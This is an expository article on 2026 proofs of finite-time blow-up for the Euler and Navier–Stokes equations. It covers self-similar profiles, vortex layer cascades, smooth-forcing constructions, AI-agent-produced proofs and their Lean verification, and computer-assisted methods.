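In May 2026, two months after Shkoller's paper, Chen proved blow-up over the whole range of α with self-similar profiles. Shao and colleagues did so too, and revised their paper in July. Their approach, Chen's and Shkoller's are all independent. Since self-similar methods worked even near α = 1/3, fixed shapes do not seem to have been the obstacle there.

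Chen started from a pattern in the simulations by Hou and Zhang. As α approached 1/3, the vorticity divided by $r^{\alpha}$ varied less and less with distance from the axis. Suppose that it does not vary at all, so that $\omega_\theta = r^{\alpha}w(z,t)$. On the axis the Euler equations then become

$$\partial_t w + 2\psi\,\partial_z w = -(1-\alpha)\,(\partial_z\psi)\,w, \qquad \psi(z) = -\int |z-y|^{\alpha}\,w(y)\,dy .$$

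Here $2\psi$ acts as the speed along the axis, and $-\partial_z\psi$ is the rate at which rings widen. The equation has only one space variable, but it is non-local because $\psi$ at each point depends on $w$ everywhere.

A computer enters the argument at α = 1/3, in part I of Chen's work. Chen built an approximate profile numerically and proved, with computer-verified bounds, that an exact one exists nearby. This limiting profile has an infinite similarity exponent γ, so it does not itself describe a blow-up. For α slightly below 1/3, Chen altered it by ordinary analysis to obtain profiles with finite γ. Part II extends these to three dimensions, again without a computer. With ε = 1/3 − α, the exponent is

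$$\gamma \approx \frac{8}{9\varepsilon},$$

or about 89 for ε = 0.01. When a tenth of the remaining time has passed, such a flow has become about 12,000 times narrower, but its vorticity has risen by only 11 percent. In the magnified picture, a large γ makes the outward motion much stronger than the motion along the axis. This allows a profile computed on the axis to determine the flow at every radius.

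Chen's theorem on finite-energy flows uses this construction only for α close to 1/3. A flow that blows up at such an α is also an example of blow-up for every smaller α, because it belongs to every rougher class.

Shao and colleagues used no computer assistance. They guess a velocity, work out the vorticity it would carry, and recover a new velocity from that vorticity. A fixed-point theorem shows that this procedure leaves some velocity unchanged, and that velocity is the profile. The method works in any dimension $d\ge3$ for α below $1-2/d$, which is 1/3 in three dimensions and 1/2 in four. It gives uncountably many profiles for every γ above a certain value. In the Burgers equation, too, giving up smoothness turned the list of separate exponents into a continuous range. Shao and colleagues' profiles are rough only at the center, whereas Shkoller's and Chen's flows are rough along the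 axis.

The exact profiles in both May results have infinite energy because they decay too slowly at large distances. To make the energy finite, the mathematicians cut off the distant part and adjust the initial flow to cancel any instabilities, of which there are at most finitely many. The resulting flows approach the self-similar shape as the blow-up nears.

| Work | Form of the blow-up | Stability proved | Computer assistance |
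|---|---|---|---|
| Shkoller | No fixed shape assumed | Small changes in the angular shape | None |
| Chen | Approaches a fixed shape | Up to finitely many directions | For the one-dimensional profile |
| Shao and colleagues | Approaches a fixed shape | Up to finitely many directions | None |

Reaching the threshold therefore did not require dropping self-similarity. Following the particles still gave Shkoller the first proof, an explicit starting flow and a form of stability that needs no corrections. The May results also make the central claim less dependent on any one long argument. If someone found an error in Shkoller's proof, there would still be two other proofs that blow-up occurs for every α below 1/3, although neither would replace the second theorem.

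### Why these flows cannot answer the prize problem

The Clay problem requires a smooth starting flow and positive viscosity, and either requirement rules out blow-up in flows without swirl. M. R. Ukhovskii and V. I. Yudovich showed in 1968 that smooth axisymmetric flows without swirl remain smooth forever, with or without viscosity. Viscosity cannot increase the largest value of $\omega_\theta/r$, so a ratio that starts finite stays finite. Bringing α closer to 1/3 therefore does not lead towards a smooth example.

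Viscosity would certainly prevent Shkoller's blow-up, though Scientific American reported that this was only likely. It would immediately smooth the sharp vorticity at the axis, and the flow would still have no swirl, so the 1968 theorem would apply from then on.

The scaling leads to the same conclusion. The core's width is about $J^2$, proportional to $(T-t)^{2/(1-3\alpha)}$. The exponent is 8 at α = 1/4 and above 2 for every positive α, but friction fades only if it is below 1/2. At α = 1/4, friction in the core would grow like $\nu(T-t)^{-15}$ relative to the other terms. A smooth blow-up in a fluid without walls needs swirl, a departure from axial symmetry or an outside force.

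## AI-written proofs that stack ever-smaller vortices

The blow-up proofs of September 2026 variously used swirl, asymmetric flow and outside forces. Several follow a construction that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over the preceding years. It uses an infinite sequence of layers of vorticity, each much finer than the one before, rather than a single shrinking shape. Each layer amplifies the next, which starts out faint, until the finer layer has the steeper velocity gradient. That layer then amplifies the one after it. The fluid's spin becomes infinite if infinitely many of these stages fit into a finite time.

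### How one layer amplifies the next

Close to a point where the fluid is at rest, a smooth flow is nearly linear, so its velocity is about $Dx$ for some matrix $D(t)$. Add to it a fine wave,

$$w(x,t) = a(t)\,\sin\bigl(k(t)\cdot x\bigr), \qquad a\cdot k = 0.$$

The vector $k$ points across the wave's crests, and its length is the wave's frequency. The vector $a$ gives the size and direction of the wave's velocity. Incompressibility makes $a$ perpendicular to $k$, so the fluid in the wave moves along the crests and does not carry the wave's own pattern with it. The term $(w\cdot\nabla)w$, which makes the Euler equations nonlinear, is therefore zero. What remains is a pair of linear equations for the wave,

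$$k' = -D^{T}k, \qquad a' = -Da + 2\,\frac{k\cdot Da}{|k|^2}\,k .$$

The first equation describes how the larger flow turns the wave's crests and changes their spacing. The second describes how that flow strengthens or weakens the wave. The second equation's last term is the pressure, which keeps $a$ perpendicular to $k$.

Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, work out how such a wave grows. The preceding layer supplies a strong shear $s$, and the older flow supplies a weaker velocity gradient $b$. At the start, two components of the new wave obey

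$$a_1' = -2b\,a_2, \qquad a_2' = -(s-b)\,a_1 .$$

Each component feeds the other, and in the right direction the wave grows exponentially at the rate $\sqrt{2b(s-b)}$. With $b=1$ and $s=51$, the rate is 10, and the wave grows by a factor of 22,000 in one unit of time. Raising $s$ to 201 doubles the rate. The growth ends because the larger flow keeps turning the crests. If the geometry is right, this turning also leaves the wave positioned to amplify the next one.

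A simplified calculation shows how the stages fit into a finite time. Suppose each layer grows at a rate equal to the previous layer's final velocity gradient, and stage $n$ lasts for a time $2^{-n}$. Suppose also that the original flow has gradient 10, and each layer finishes with four times the gradient of the last.

| Layer | Time of growth | Growth rate | Amplification | Gradient at start | Gradient at end |
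|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 10 | 148 | 0.27 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 40 | 22,000 | 0.007 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 160 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 640 |
| 4 | 0.875 to 0.9375 | 640 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2,560 |

The times ½, ¼, ⅛, … add up to 1, so the gradient is infinite at time 1. Later layers can start with almost no strength because the amplification increases so quickly from one layer to the next. If the gradient only doubled at each stage, every layer would grow by the same factor of 148, and later layers would have to start stronger than earlier ones.

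A wave's speed is roughly its velocity gradient divided by its frequency. If layer $n$ has frequency $16^n$, its final speed is about $10/4^n$, and the speeds of all the layers add up to no more than 10/3. The spin can therefore become infinite while the fluid's speed stays bounded.

### Why the leftover force was the obstacle

These waves solve the Euler equations exactly only on a linear flow that fills all of space. A usable layer has to fit inside a small region, where the larger flow is only approximately linear. Both differences leave an error term in the equations.

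The construction pays for this error with an outside force. In the notation $N(u)=f$ that Tao uses for a general equation of motion, suppose that the coarse flow satisfies $N(u_{lo})=f_{lo}$. After adding the fine layer $u_{hi}$, one defines the extra force as whatever is needed,

$$f_{hi} = N(u_{lo}+u_{hi}) - N(u_{lo}).$$

The combined flow is then an exact solution with the force $f_{lo}+f_{hi}$. Laín-Sanclemente (2026) explains in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* that the force also creates each layer in turn. The preceding layer then amplifies the new one.

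The total force is an infinite sum, and the difficulty is to keep it smooth at the moment of blow-up. Differentiating a wave of frequency $q$ multiplies its size by about $q$. Suppose that a layer of frequency $q$ leaves an error of size $q^{-3/2}$. The first derivative of the error has size $q^{-1/2}$, which is 0.01 for $q=10^4$ and 0.0001 for $q=10^8$. But the second derivative has size $q^{1/2}$, which is 100 and 10,000 at the same two frequencies, so it grows without limit as the layers get finer. Such a force belongs to the class $C^{1,1/2}$ at best. For the force to be smooth, the errors have to shrink faster than every negative power of $q$.

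Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa came close to this borderline for the Euler equations in *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations...* (2023). They and their collaborators obtained further results for related equations. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* and Alpöge and Buckmaster's *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing* summarize these results.

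| Equations | Flow before blow-up | Force up to the blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | Velocity in $C^{3,1/2}$ (Hölder continuous third derivatives) | $C^{1,1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any small ε |
| Porous medium (IPM) | Smooth | Smooth in space, but only bounded in time |
| Boussinesq | Smooth | $C^{1,\alpha}$ in the momentum equation, with α below about 0.155 |
| Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction | Smooth | $C^{1,\varepsilon}$ for some small ε, with a finite integral over time |

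These were real blow-ups, because the frictionless equations still have well-behaved solutions for a short time when the force is $C^{1,\alpha}$. But statements C and D of the Clay problem require a force with derivatives of every order. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had also used layers to make an Euler flow blow up without a force, although they needed a $C^{1,\alpha}$ starting velocity that was rough at one point.

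The porous-medium result contained the idea that later produced smooth forces. One can add a small extra layer to cancel the roughest part of the error, then another to cancel the roughest part of what is left. Laín-Sanclemente notes that a fixed number of corrections gives a force with any chosen number of derivatives. If the number of corrections increases from layer to layer, the force becomes smooth. Suppose the error of layer $n$ has size $q_n^{-n}$. Its derivative of order $m$ then has size $q_n^{m-n}$, which is tiny when $n$ is larger than $m$. For the tenth derivative, the first ten layers may contribute large but finite amounts, and the remaining layers add almost nothing.

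### Smooth forces, with help from language models

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had worked on the neural-network searches, extended this program with language models. They gave Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex ideas from their own earlier work on porous media and from the published literature. They date their first blow-up solution to 15 August 2026 and its verification in Lean to 22 August. On the night of 7–8 September they released results with smooth forces for the porous-medium, Boussinesq and Euler equations.

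*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), coauthored by Matei Coiculescu, made the force in the porous media blow-up smooth in time as well as in space.

The Boussinesq proof has the easiest mechanism to picture. Cold, heavy fluid lies on top of warm, light fluid, so any small upward movement carries warm fluid into colder surroundings, where buoyancy pushes it further. If the temperature falls with height at the rate $A$, a suitably oriented wave grows at the rate $\sqrt{A}$. The wave's temperature gradient is its amplitude times its frequency. A wave with an amplitude of 0.01 and a frequency of a million therefore has a gradient of 10,000, so the next wave can grow at a rate of 100. The temperature gradient becomes infinite while the temperature stays bounded.

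Each wave also sets up a shear that would disturb the growth of the next. To prevent this, Alpöge and Buckmaster rotate each wave after it has grown, together with the temperature gradient, so that buoyancy briefly opposes the wave's vorticity and reduces it to zero. The steep temperature gradient remains, and they hold the wave in this position while the next one grows. They also increase the order of the corrections with each layer, so the total force has derivatives of every order, in both space and time, up to and including the moment of blow-up.

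The Euler flow is axisymmetric with swirl and starts from smooth data. In such flows the square of the swirl acts like temperature, as it did near the cylinder wall, so a Boussinesq mechanism is useful for the Euler equations. Because the flow is driven by an external force, however, the result did not settle whether an unforced fluid can blow up.

### An Euler blow-up with no force

OpenAI announced an answer to that question on 8 September, along with its Navier–Stokes proof. Its paper *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* gives a smooth starting velocity, defined on the whole space and zero outside a bounded region, from which an unforced Euler flow blows up.

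Without a force, a layer cannot be switched on partway through, so every layer has to be present in the starting flow, weak enough not to disrupt it until that layer is needed. There is also no force to absorb the errors. The proof solves both problems by building a chain of exact Euler solutions, each called the child of the one before. A parent flow has a strong shear at the center by a certain time. The proof adds a wave that this shear will amplify, then a long series of corrections that make the sum an exact Euler solution again. The child has a stronger shear than its parent at a slightly later time, and becomes the parent for the next stage.

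The corrections are delicate because a small error in the starting velocity could grow along with the wave. Instead of guessing the starting velocity, the proof fixes where particles must be at two different times and works out the velocity that takes them there. This resembles aiming a ball so that it lands at a given place at a given moment, and it works only if one throw reaches the target. If ξ is a particle's displacement from its path in the parent flow, a simplified, one-dimensional version of its equation of motion is

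$$\xi'' + K\xi = 0,$$

where $K$ measures the curvature of the pressure. For positive $K$ this is the equation of a spring. A particle that leaves $\xi=0$ with velocity $v$ is at

$$\xi(t) = \frac{v}{\sqrt K}\,\sin\bigl(\sqrt K\,t\bigr).$$

If $K=100$, the particle returns to zero at time π/10 whatever its starting velocity $v$, so its position at that time does not determine $v$. If $K\le1$, the particle first returns at time π or later, so over a time of at most 1, each endpoint corresponds to exactly one starting velocity.

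So $K$ must not build up as layers are added. The proof uses a lopsided wave that is very steep at the center and slopes back gently everywhere else. This wave keeps the strong shear needed for the next layer but adds little positive curvature to the pressure. An ordinary sine wave slopes as steeply downwards as upwards, and its pressure would raise $K$ in half of each wavelength.

The last step adds all the starting velocities together. In the simplified calculation above, layer 10 would grow by a factor of about $10^{1112}$ from an initial velocity gradient of around $10^{-1105}$. Its frequency would be only about $10^{12}$, so even the fiftieth derivative of its starting velocity would be negligible. The combined starting flow is therefore smooth. If the Euler solution from this start stayed smooth up to and beyond the time $T$ at which the stages accumulate, the velocity gradients in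 the chain would have to stay bounded, because Euler solutions that start close together stay close together for as long as they are smooth. But the gradients grow without limit, so the flow must blow up at time $T$ or earlier.

Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, rewrote this proof in October and clarified what it establishes. The proof shows that blow-up occurs no later than time $T$, but it does not give the exact time, locate the singularity, or show that nearby starting flows also blow up.

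In November, Alpöge and colleagues published a second unforced proof, for periodic space, which gives more detail. It begins with a shear flow. The velocity along the first axis is $\sin(2\pi x_2)$, where $x_2$ is the position along the second axis, and the velocity along the third axis is a small multiple of that. As in the earlier proof, they choose each starting velocity by fixing the final positions of the particles. But the intermediate flows are approximate solutions, and each stage corrects the error left by the previous one, so no error remains in the limit. A small ratio ε describes the geometry at each stage, and the wave grows by a factor of at least a constant times $e^{1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$. This exponential is about 22,000 for ε = 1/100 and 490 million for ε = 1/400, and the proof makes ε smaller at each stage. The vorticity becomes infinite at the center, while the speed stays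 bounded and the velocity has a smooth limit everywhere else.

### OpenAI's run

According to OpenAI's own account, it launched its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumors that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Nearly 100 agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with tools, then produced the Euler proof in about 50 hours. News reports had disagreed about the launch date and the size of the Euler run. The 1 September date fits the rest of the timeline, because the agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also gives 1 September. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August.

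OpenAI described the model, which was internal, as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Its agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could exchange messages, and set them to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave some groups statements A and B, that flows stay smooth, and gave others C and D, that flows can break down.

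The Euler equations were on a list of problems that OpenAI considered easier. When the agents solved the Euler problem, the company moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. During the run, it also replaced the model with a further trained version and used Codex to pass each group's most useful insights to the others, including the group that succeeded. People therefore chose the problems, moved effort to the most promising one and decided when groups should share results, although OpenAI says the intermediate results came from the agents.

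| | Navier–Stokes | All problems |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | About 10,000 in the successful group | Not given |
| Time to the proof | About 88 hours from the first launch | |
| Time to write and check it in Lean | A further 17 hours, with GPT-6 Astra | |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Text produced by the model | About 130 billion tokens (word fragments) | About 300 billion tokens |

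OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios.

### Why Navier–Stokes needed a different flow

The Euler layers would not survive in a viscous fluid. Friction damps a wave of frequency $k$ at the rate $\nu k^2$. In the simplified calculation, layer 4 has frequency 65,536 and grows at the rate 640, but with $\nu = 1$ friction would damp it at a rate of about 4 billion. The layer could grow only if its frequency were below about 25. Its final speed, which is its gradient divided by its frequency, would then be at least 100. In general, a layer that grows faster than friction damps it must end with a speed above $\sqrt{\nu s}$, where $s$ is the gradient of the layer before it. As the gradients became infinite, the speeds would too, as they must in any Navier–Stokes blow-up.

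OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* uses a single vortex instead. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, both up and down. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward, while friction carries some of the spin back outwards. The core's radius shrinks slightly faster than its height, and the spin and the speed along the axis become infinite. The core's energy still tends to zero, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows.

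The vortex, which OpenAI compares to spaghetti, stretches extremely slowly. Its ratio of height to radius grows like $(T-t)^{-h}$, with $h$ below 1/100, so it increases tenfold only when the remaining time, $T-t$, falls by a factor of more than $10^{100}$.

Friction never becomes negligible in this flow. It acts across the core at a rate proportional to $\nu/(T-t)$, and the inward motion carries fluid across the core at a rate proportional to $1/(T-t)$, so both stay in the main balance of forces until the blow-up. OpenAI's agents had the Euler proof available but did not use the strategy that the February theorem restricts, which is to find a frictionless blow-up and add friction as a fading correction.

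The force is needed where the vortex meets the calmer fluid around it. Inside the core, the leading terms of the equations balance without a force. Farther out, the fluid only circles the axis, and its motion satisfies the equations exactly. The two flows do not match in the ring between them, and joining them would require a force that becomes infinite at the blow-up.

The proof cancels the infinite part by adding small, rapidly varying pulses of motion in the ring. Their velocity averages to zero around the ring, but they still transport momentum. For example, if a pulse's outward speed and spin both vary like $\cos\theta$, each averages to zero, but their product $\cos^2\theta$ averages to ½. Fluid moving outwards has more spin than average and fluid moving inwards has less, so both movements carry spin outwards. The vortex requires transport of both spin and axial momentum, and two families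 of pulses supply the right mixture.

An exponentially small force starts each pulse, and the shear around the vortex amplifies the pulse. The same shear shortens its wavelength until friction overtakes the growth and the pulse dies away. New pulses appear on finer and finer scales as the blow-up approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining singular parts, leaving a smooth force. The fluid starts at rest, and both the flow and the force stay inside a bounded region. This flow proves statement C, and repeating it in every cell of a periodic space proves D.

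Laín-Sanclemente lists this proof with the layer constructions, and Scientific American traced its approach to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It shares much with their method, including the smooth leftover force and the fine waves that a larger flow amplifies on ever smaller scales. But in the layer constructions each wave eventually takes over from the one before, while in this proof the pulses only repair the equations around the single vortex that blows up.

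The force can also be extremely weak. In late November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* showed that for any positive limit, some smooth starting flow blows up under a force that stays below it. The proof takes the flow from shortly before the blow-up as a new starting flow and magnifies it. Magnifying lengths a hundredfold makes the force a million times weaker. This never makes the force exactly zero, and removing it altogether took a different method.

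### How the proofs avoid the February theorem

The theorem of Constantin and colleagues concerns a smooth, frictionless, axisymmetric flow that keeps one shape as it shrinks. The unforced Euler blow-ups are not axisymmetric and do not keep one shape. According to Laín-Sanclemente, a self-similar solution describes the flow at every scale near the blow-up, whereas a layer construction describes it only at a sequence of separate scales. The layers also do not repeat one pattern at those scales, because each has to grow by a larger factor than the last.

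The forced Euler flow of Alpöge and Buckmaster is closer to the theorem's setting because it is axisymmetric, but it has no fixed profile, and the theorem does not allow for a force. OpenAI's viscous vortex keeps a fixed leading shape, but the theorem does not apply to it either. The theorem covers frictionless flows with a single shrinking length, while this shape shrinks at two different rates and has friction in its main balance.

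The neural-network searches could not have found the layered flows, because they looked for one fixed profile. Direct simulation would not have found the flows in OpenAI's Euler proof either. The proof sets the number of correction terms for a wave of frequency $k$ to $k^{0.000001}$, rounded down. Even two terms require a frequency of at least $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which has about 301,000 digits. No computer grid could represent a wave that fine, but the proof only needs inequalities that hold once the frequency is large enough. Mathematicians often choose such extreme constants to make a proof easier to write, and much lower frequencies might work.

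### What a Lean check establishes

To check a proof in Lean, someone has to write the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. For long arguments that a model produced in a few days, passing this check is much stronger evidence than a quick reading by experts. Scientific American reported that the check "all but guarantees" that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine gave it as the reason for mathematicians' confidence.

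The guarantee covers only the theorem as written in Lean, so people still have to check that it matches the problem they care about. If a formal version of statement C didn't require the force to be smooth at the moment of blow-up, it would be easy to prove but worthless, because any flow that blows up is a solution for some force. This check is manageable because the statement is far shorter than the proof.

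Alpöge and Buckmaster verified their first solution on 22 August, but that check does not cover the later, simpler proof in their Boussinesq paper. They called the model's first account of their work "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics" and spent weeks with Claude and Codex making the argument readable.

A proof can pass a Lean check without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that solving such problems is only a proxy for the main goal of mathematical understanding. The proofs rewritten that autumn show that understanding a proof can help simplify it. By 27 November, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University had written a two-part exposition of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and then simplified the proof. They found that a different flow outside the core made three stages of the original construction unnecessary,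 although the proof would have passed a Lean check with or without them. They also replaced the original's repeated cycles of pulse corrections, after an initial step, with equations that determine the corrections for several neighboring scales together.

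## Proofs that start from a numerical solution

Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's unforced Navier–Stokes proof of 20 November 2026 starts from a numerical flow that almost satisfies the equations, instead of stacking layers of vortices. They proved that an exact flow that blows up lies close to the numerical one. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a computer-assisted proof. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) lists earlier examples from fluid mechanics, including Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou's proof of blow-up beside a wall and proofs about overhanging water waves, imploding gases and viscous flows that repeat in time.

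### From an approximate answer to an exact one

Suppose that trial and error has shown that 1.414 almost solves the equation $x^2=2$. To prove that an exact solution lies nearby, write $f(x)=x^2-2$. The residual at 1.414 is

$$f(1.414) = -0.000604.$$

Between 1.414 and 1.415, the derivative $2x$ of $f(x)=x^2-2$ is at least 2.828, so $f$ rises by at least 0.002828 over that interval. It only needs to rise by 0.000604 to reach zero, so an exact solution lies between the two numbers. The proof uses bounds on the error and the derivative, and it does not require knowing √2 in advance. The equation $x^2+10^{-8}=0$, which $x=0$ nearly solves, fails the test because the derivative at $x=0$ is zero.

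A fluid's profile is a whole function, so there is no single number to push past zero. Mathematicians use a form of the argument that also works for functions. Define a correction rule

$$N(x) = x - \frac{x^2-2}{2.828},$$

which leaves $x$ unchanged exactly when $x^2=2$. The rule moves 1.414 by about 0.000214. It also brings any two points within 0.001 of 1.414 closer together, to at most 0.00071 times their original distance. Every point in this interval therefore stays in it, and repeated corrections converge to a single point that the rule no longer moves. That point is √2. In general, if the first correction has size ε and the rule shrinks distances by a factor $q$ within a distance $r$ of the starting guess, an exact solution exists within that distance whenever

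$$\varepsilon + q\,r \le r, \qquad q<1.$$

For a fluid, the numerical profile is the guess, and instead of dividing by 2.828, one solves a linear equation for the correction. Most of the work is in bounding how much this step can enlarge the residual. If it can enlarge errors a millionfold, a residual of $10^{-7}$ may need a correction of 0.1, which is probably too large for the argument to work. With the same enlargement, a residual of $10^{-13}$ would need a correction of only $10^{-7}$.

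Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so it cannot supply proven bounds. Interval arithmetic replaces each number by a lower and an upper bound, and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. For example,

$$[1.414,\,1.415]^2 = [1.999396,\ 2.002225].$$

This calculation covers every number between 1.414 and 1.415, so a finite computation can prove a statement about infinitely many points. But the bounds can be too wide. For $x(1-x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.25. Splitting the range into ten equal pieces lowers the bound to 0.30, and using a hundred lowers it to 0.255. In a fluid calculation the pieces cover a region of space, so tight bounds can take a lot of computing.

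Before the autumn, Buckmaster was already working on proofs that start from a numerical solution. The abstract of a talk he gave in July 2026 describes using high-precision profiles and interval arithmetic to prove self-similar blow-up in fluid equations (quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer, 2026).

### Controlling disturbances until the blow-up

A proof can also follow the flow through time without first finding an exact profile. Magnify the flow as it shrinks, and measure time by $s=-\log(T-t)$, which goes to infinity as the blow-up approaches. Let $E(s)$ be the distance between the magnified flow and the numerical profile. For a stable profile, the aim is an inequality of the form

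$$E' \le -aE + bE^2 + \varepsilon .$$

The first term is the rate at which small disturbances die away, the second is the effect of disturbances on each other, and ε comes from the residual. For example, if $a=0.1$, $b=5$, $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $E=0.01$, the right side is −0.0004, so $E$ is falling. A flow that starts within 0.01 of the profile can therefore never get farther than that from it. Its magnified shape stays nearly the same forever, so the real flow must blow up.

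The residual must be below a threshold. With the same $a$ and $b$, an ε above 0.0005 makes the right side positive for every $E$, so the inequality proves nothing. A profile with weaker damping needs a smaller residual.

An unstable profile has directions in which disturbances grow, and the starting flow must compensate for them. Suppose that the disturbance $x$ in one such direction obeys

$$x' = x + e(s), \qquad |e(s)|\le\varepsilon .$$

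If $x$ ever exceeds ε, it grows without limit, and if it falls below −ε, it decreases without limit. Some starting values between −2ε and 2ε lead to the first outcome and others to the second. The outcome cannot switch directly between the two as the starting value varies continuously, so $x$ stays bounded forever for at least one starting value in between. The proof shows that such a value exists without calculating it.

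### Chen and Hou's blow-up beside a wall

Chen and Hou made their proof public in 2022 and published it in 2025. It concerns the flow that Luo and Hou simulated in a cylinder in 2013. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), Chen and Hou needed a few years to find a self-similar version of that flow. Their numerical profile has a similarity exponent γ of about 2.92, the same as that of the stable profile Wang and colleagues found with a neural network. Because the profile is stable, Chen and Hou could compute it by following the magnified flow until it almost stopped changing.

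They then proved that small disturbances to the profile stay small. The title of their paper calls the blow-up "nearly self-similar" because the flow stays close to a numerically computed shape until it blows up. The same method proves blow-up for the Boussinesq equations.

The damping is weak compared with the effects it has to overcome. A disturbance in one place affects the velocity everywhere, and a loose bound on this influence would exceed the damping. Chen and Hou derived bounds close to the best possible, partly with methods from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible. They measured a disturbance by its largest weighted value, together with a measure of its roughness. The usual measure, a weighted average of the disturbance's square, fails because the flow away from the wall makes that average grow.

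Some of the long-range influence was still too strong. Chen and Hou separated it into a finite number of components, computed how the flow responds to each of them, and bounded the numerical errors rigorously. They used the computer to find the profile and to carry out much of the stability proof, and used analysis by hand to reduce an infinite set of possible disturbances to a finite calculation.

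The theorem shows that a smooth starting flow with finite energy and no outside force can blow up. It uses two of the four ways to make the Clay problem easier, leaving out viscosity and adding a wall. Because γ is near 2.92, adding viscosity as a small correction cannot turn the result into a Navier–Stokes blow-up.

Hou nevertheless expected the method to be useful for viscous fluids. In the California Institute of Technology's announcement, *Mathematicians resolve a longstanding open problem for the so-called 3D Euler singularity* (2022), he said that he had found a "promising blowup candidate for Navier-Stokes" and needed the right formulation to prove it. *Quantitative classification of potential Navier-Stokes singularities beyond the blow-up time* (2025) describes a numerical candidate that Hou found for the axisymmetric equations. The candidate remains unproved.

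### Why a viscous blow-up cannot keep one exact shape

The Navier–Stokes equations have a symmetry of scale. If $u(x,t)$ is a solution, then so is

$$u^{\lambda}(x,t) = \lambda\,u(\lambda x,\lambda^2 t)$$

for every positive λ, with the same viscosity. As *Self-similar solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (2018) explains, Leray saw that a solution which this change of scale leaves unaltered, and which exists before time zero, must become singular at time zero. The symmetry links lengths to the square root of time, so γ has to be 1/2.

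Such a flow has the form $u=(T-t)^{-1/2}\,U\bigl(x/\sqrt{T-t}\bigr)$, and its profile satisfies

$$\tfrac12 U + \tfrac12 (y\cdot\nabla)U + (U\cdot\nabla)U + \nabla P = \nu\,\Delta U .$$

The 1996 proof of Nečas, Růžička and Šverák that no such profile exists depends on the quantity

$$\Pi = \tfrac12|U|^2 + P + \tfrac12\,y\cdot U ,$$

which combines the pressure $P$ with the velocity. Let $V=U+\tfrac12 y$ be the velocity of the fluid in the magnified picture, and let Ω be the profile's vorticity. The profile equation then gives

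$$V\cdot\nabla\Pi - \nu\,\Delta\Pi = -\nu|\Omega|^2 .$$

The right side is never positive, so Π cannot have a peak anywhere in the fluid unless it is constant. If the profile fades at large distances, Π tends to zero there, and it must therefore be zero or negative everywhere. For a profile that fades quickly enough, integrating the same equation over all space gives

$$\int \Pi\,dy = \frac{2\nu}{3}\int|\Omega|^2\,dy ,$$

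which cannot be negative. Both statements can hold only if Π and Ω are zero throughout. A flow without vorticity that fades at large distances does not move at all, so the profile is zero.

Tsai's 1998 extension also covers self-similar flows that have finite energy, and lose finite energy to friction, in a region around the blow-up point. Changing the flow far away does not avoid this result if the flow remains exactly self-similar near the blow-up. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) calls exact shrinking solutions of the unforced equations "strongly constrained". Expanding solutions are much easier to find. The same paper notes that Jia and Šverák constructed viscous flows that keep one shape as they expand, even when the starting flow is strong.

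### Flows that repeat their shape

If the blow-up happens at $x=0$ and time zero, a discretely self-similar flow satisfies $u^{\lambda}=u$ for one particular λ above 1 and its powers, rather than for every λ. In the magnified picture, the flow repeats a cycle of shapes. Shkoller compared a fixed shape to one frame of a film, and a discretely self-similar flow is like a short loop of film that repeats, smaller and faster each time.

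With λ = 2, for instance, the shape halves in size during each cycle and the fluid becomes twice as fast. The remaining time falls to a quarter. If the blow-up is one unit of time away, the cycles last 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into that unit. The speed need not rise steadily. A formula with the right pattern is

$$\text{speed} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T-t}}\left(2+\cos\frac{2\pi s}{\log 4}\right), \qquad s=-\log(T-t).$$

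| Time left | Speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1.41 |
| 1/4 | 6 |
| 1/8 | 2.83 |
| 1/16 | 12 |

The speed drops by about half in the middle of each cycle, but it doubles from one cycle to the next.

The argument against fixed shapes fails for these flows because the magnified flow now changes with $s$. The equation for Π becomes

$$\partial_s\Pi + V\cdot\nabla\Pi - \nu\,\Delta\Pi = \partial_s P - \nu|\Omega|^2 .$$

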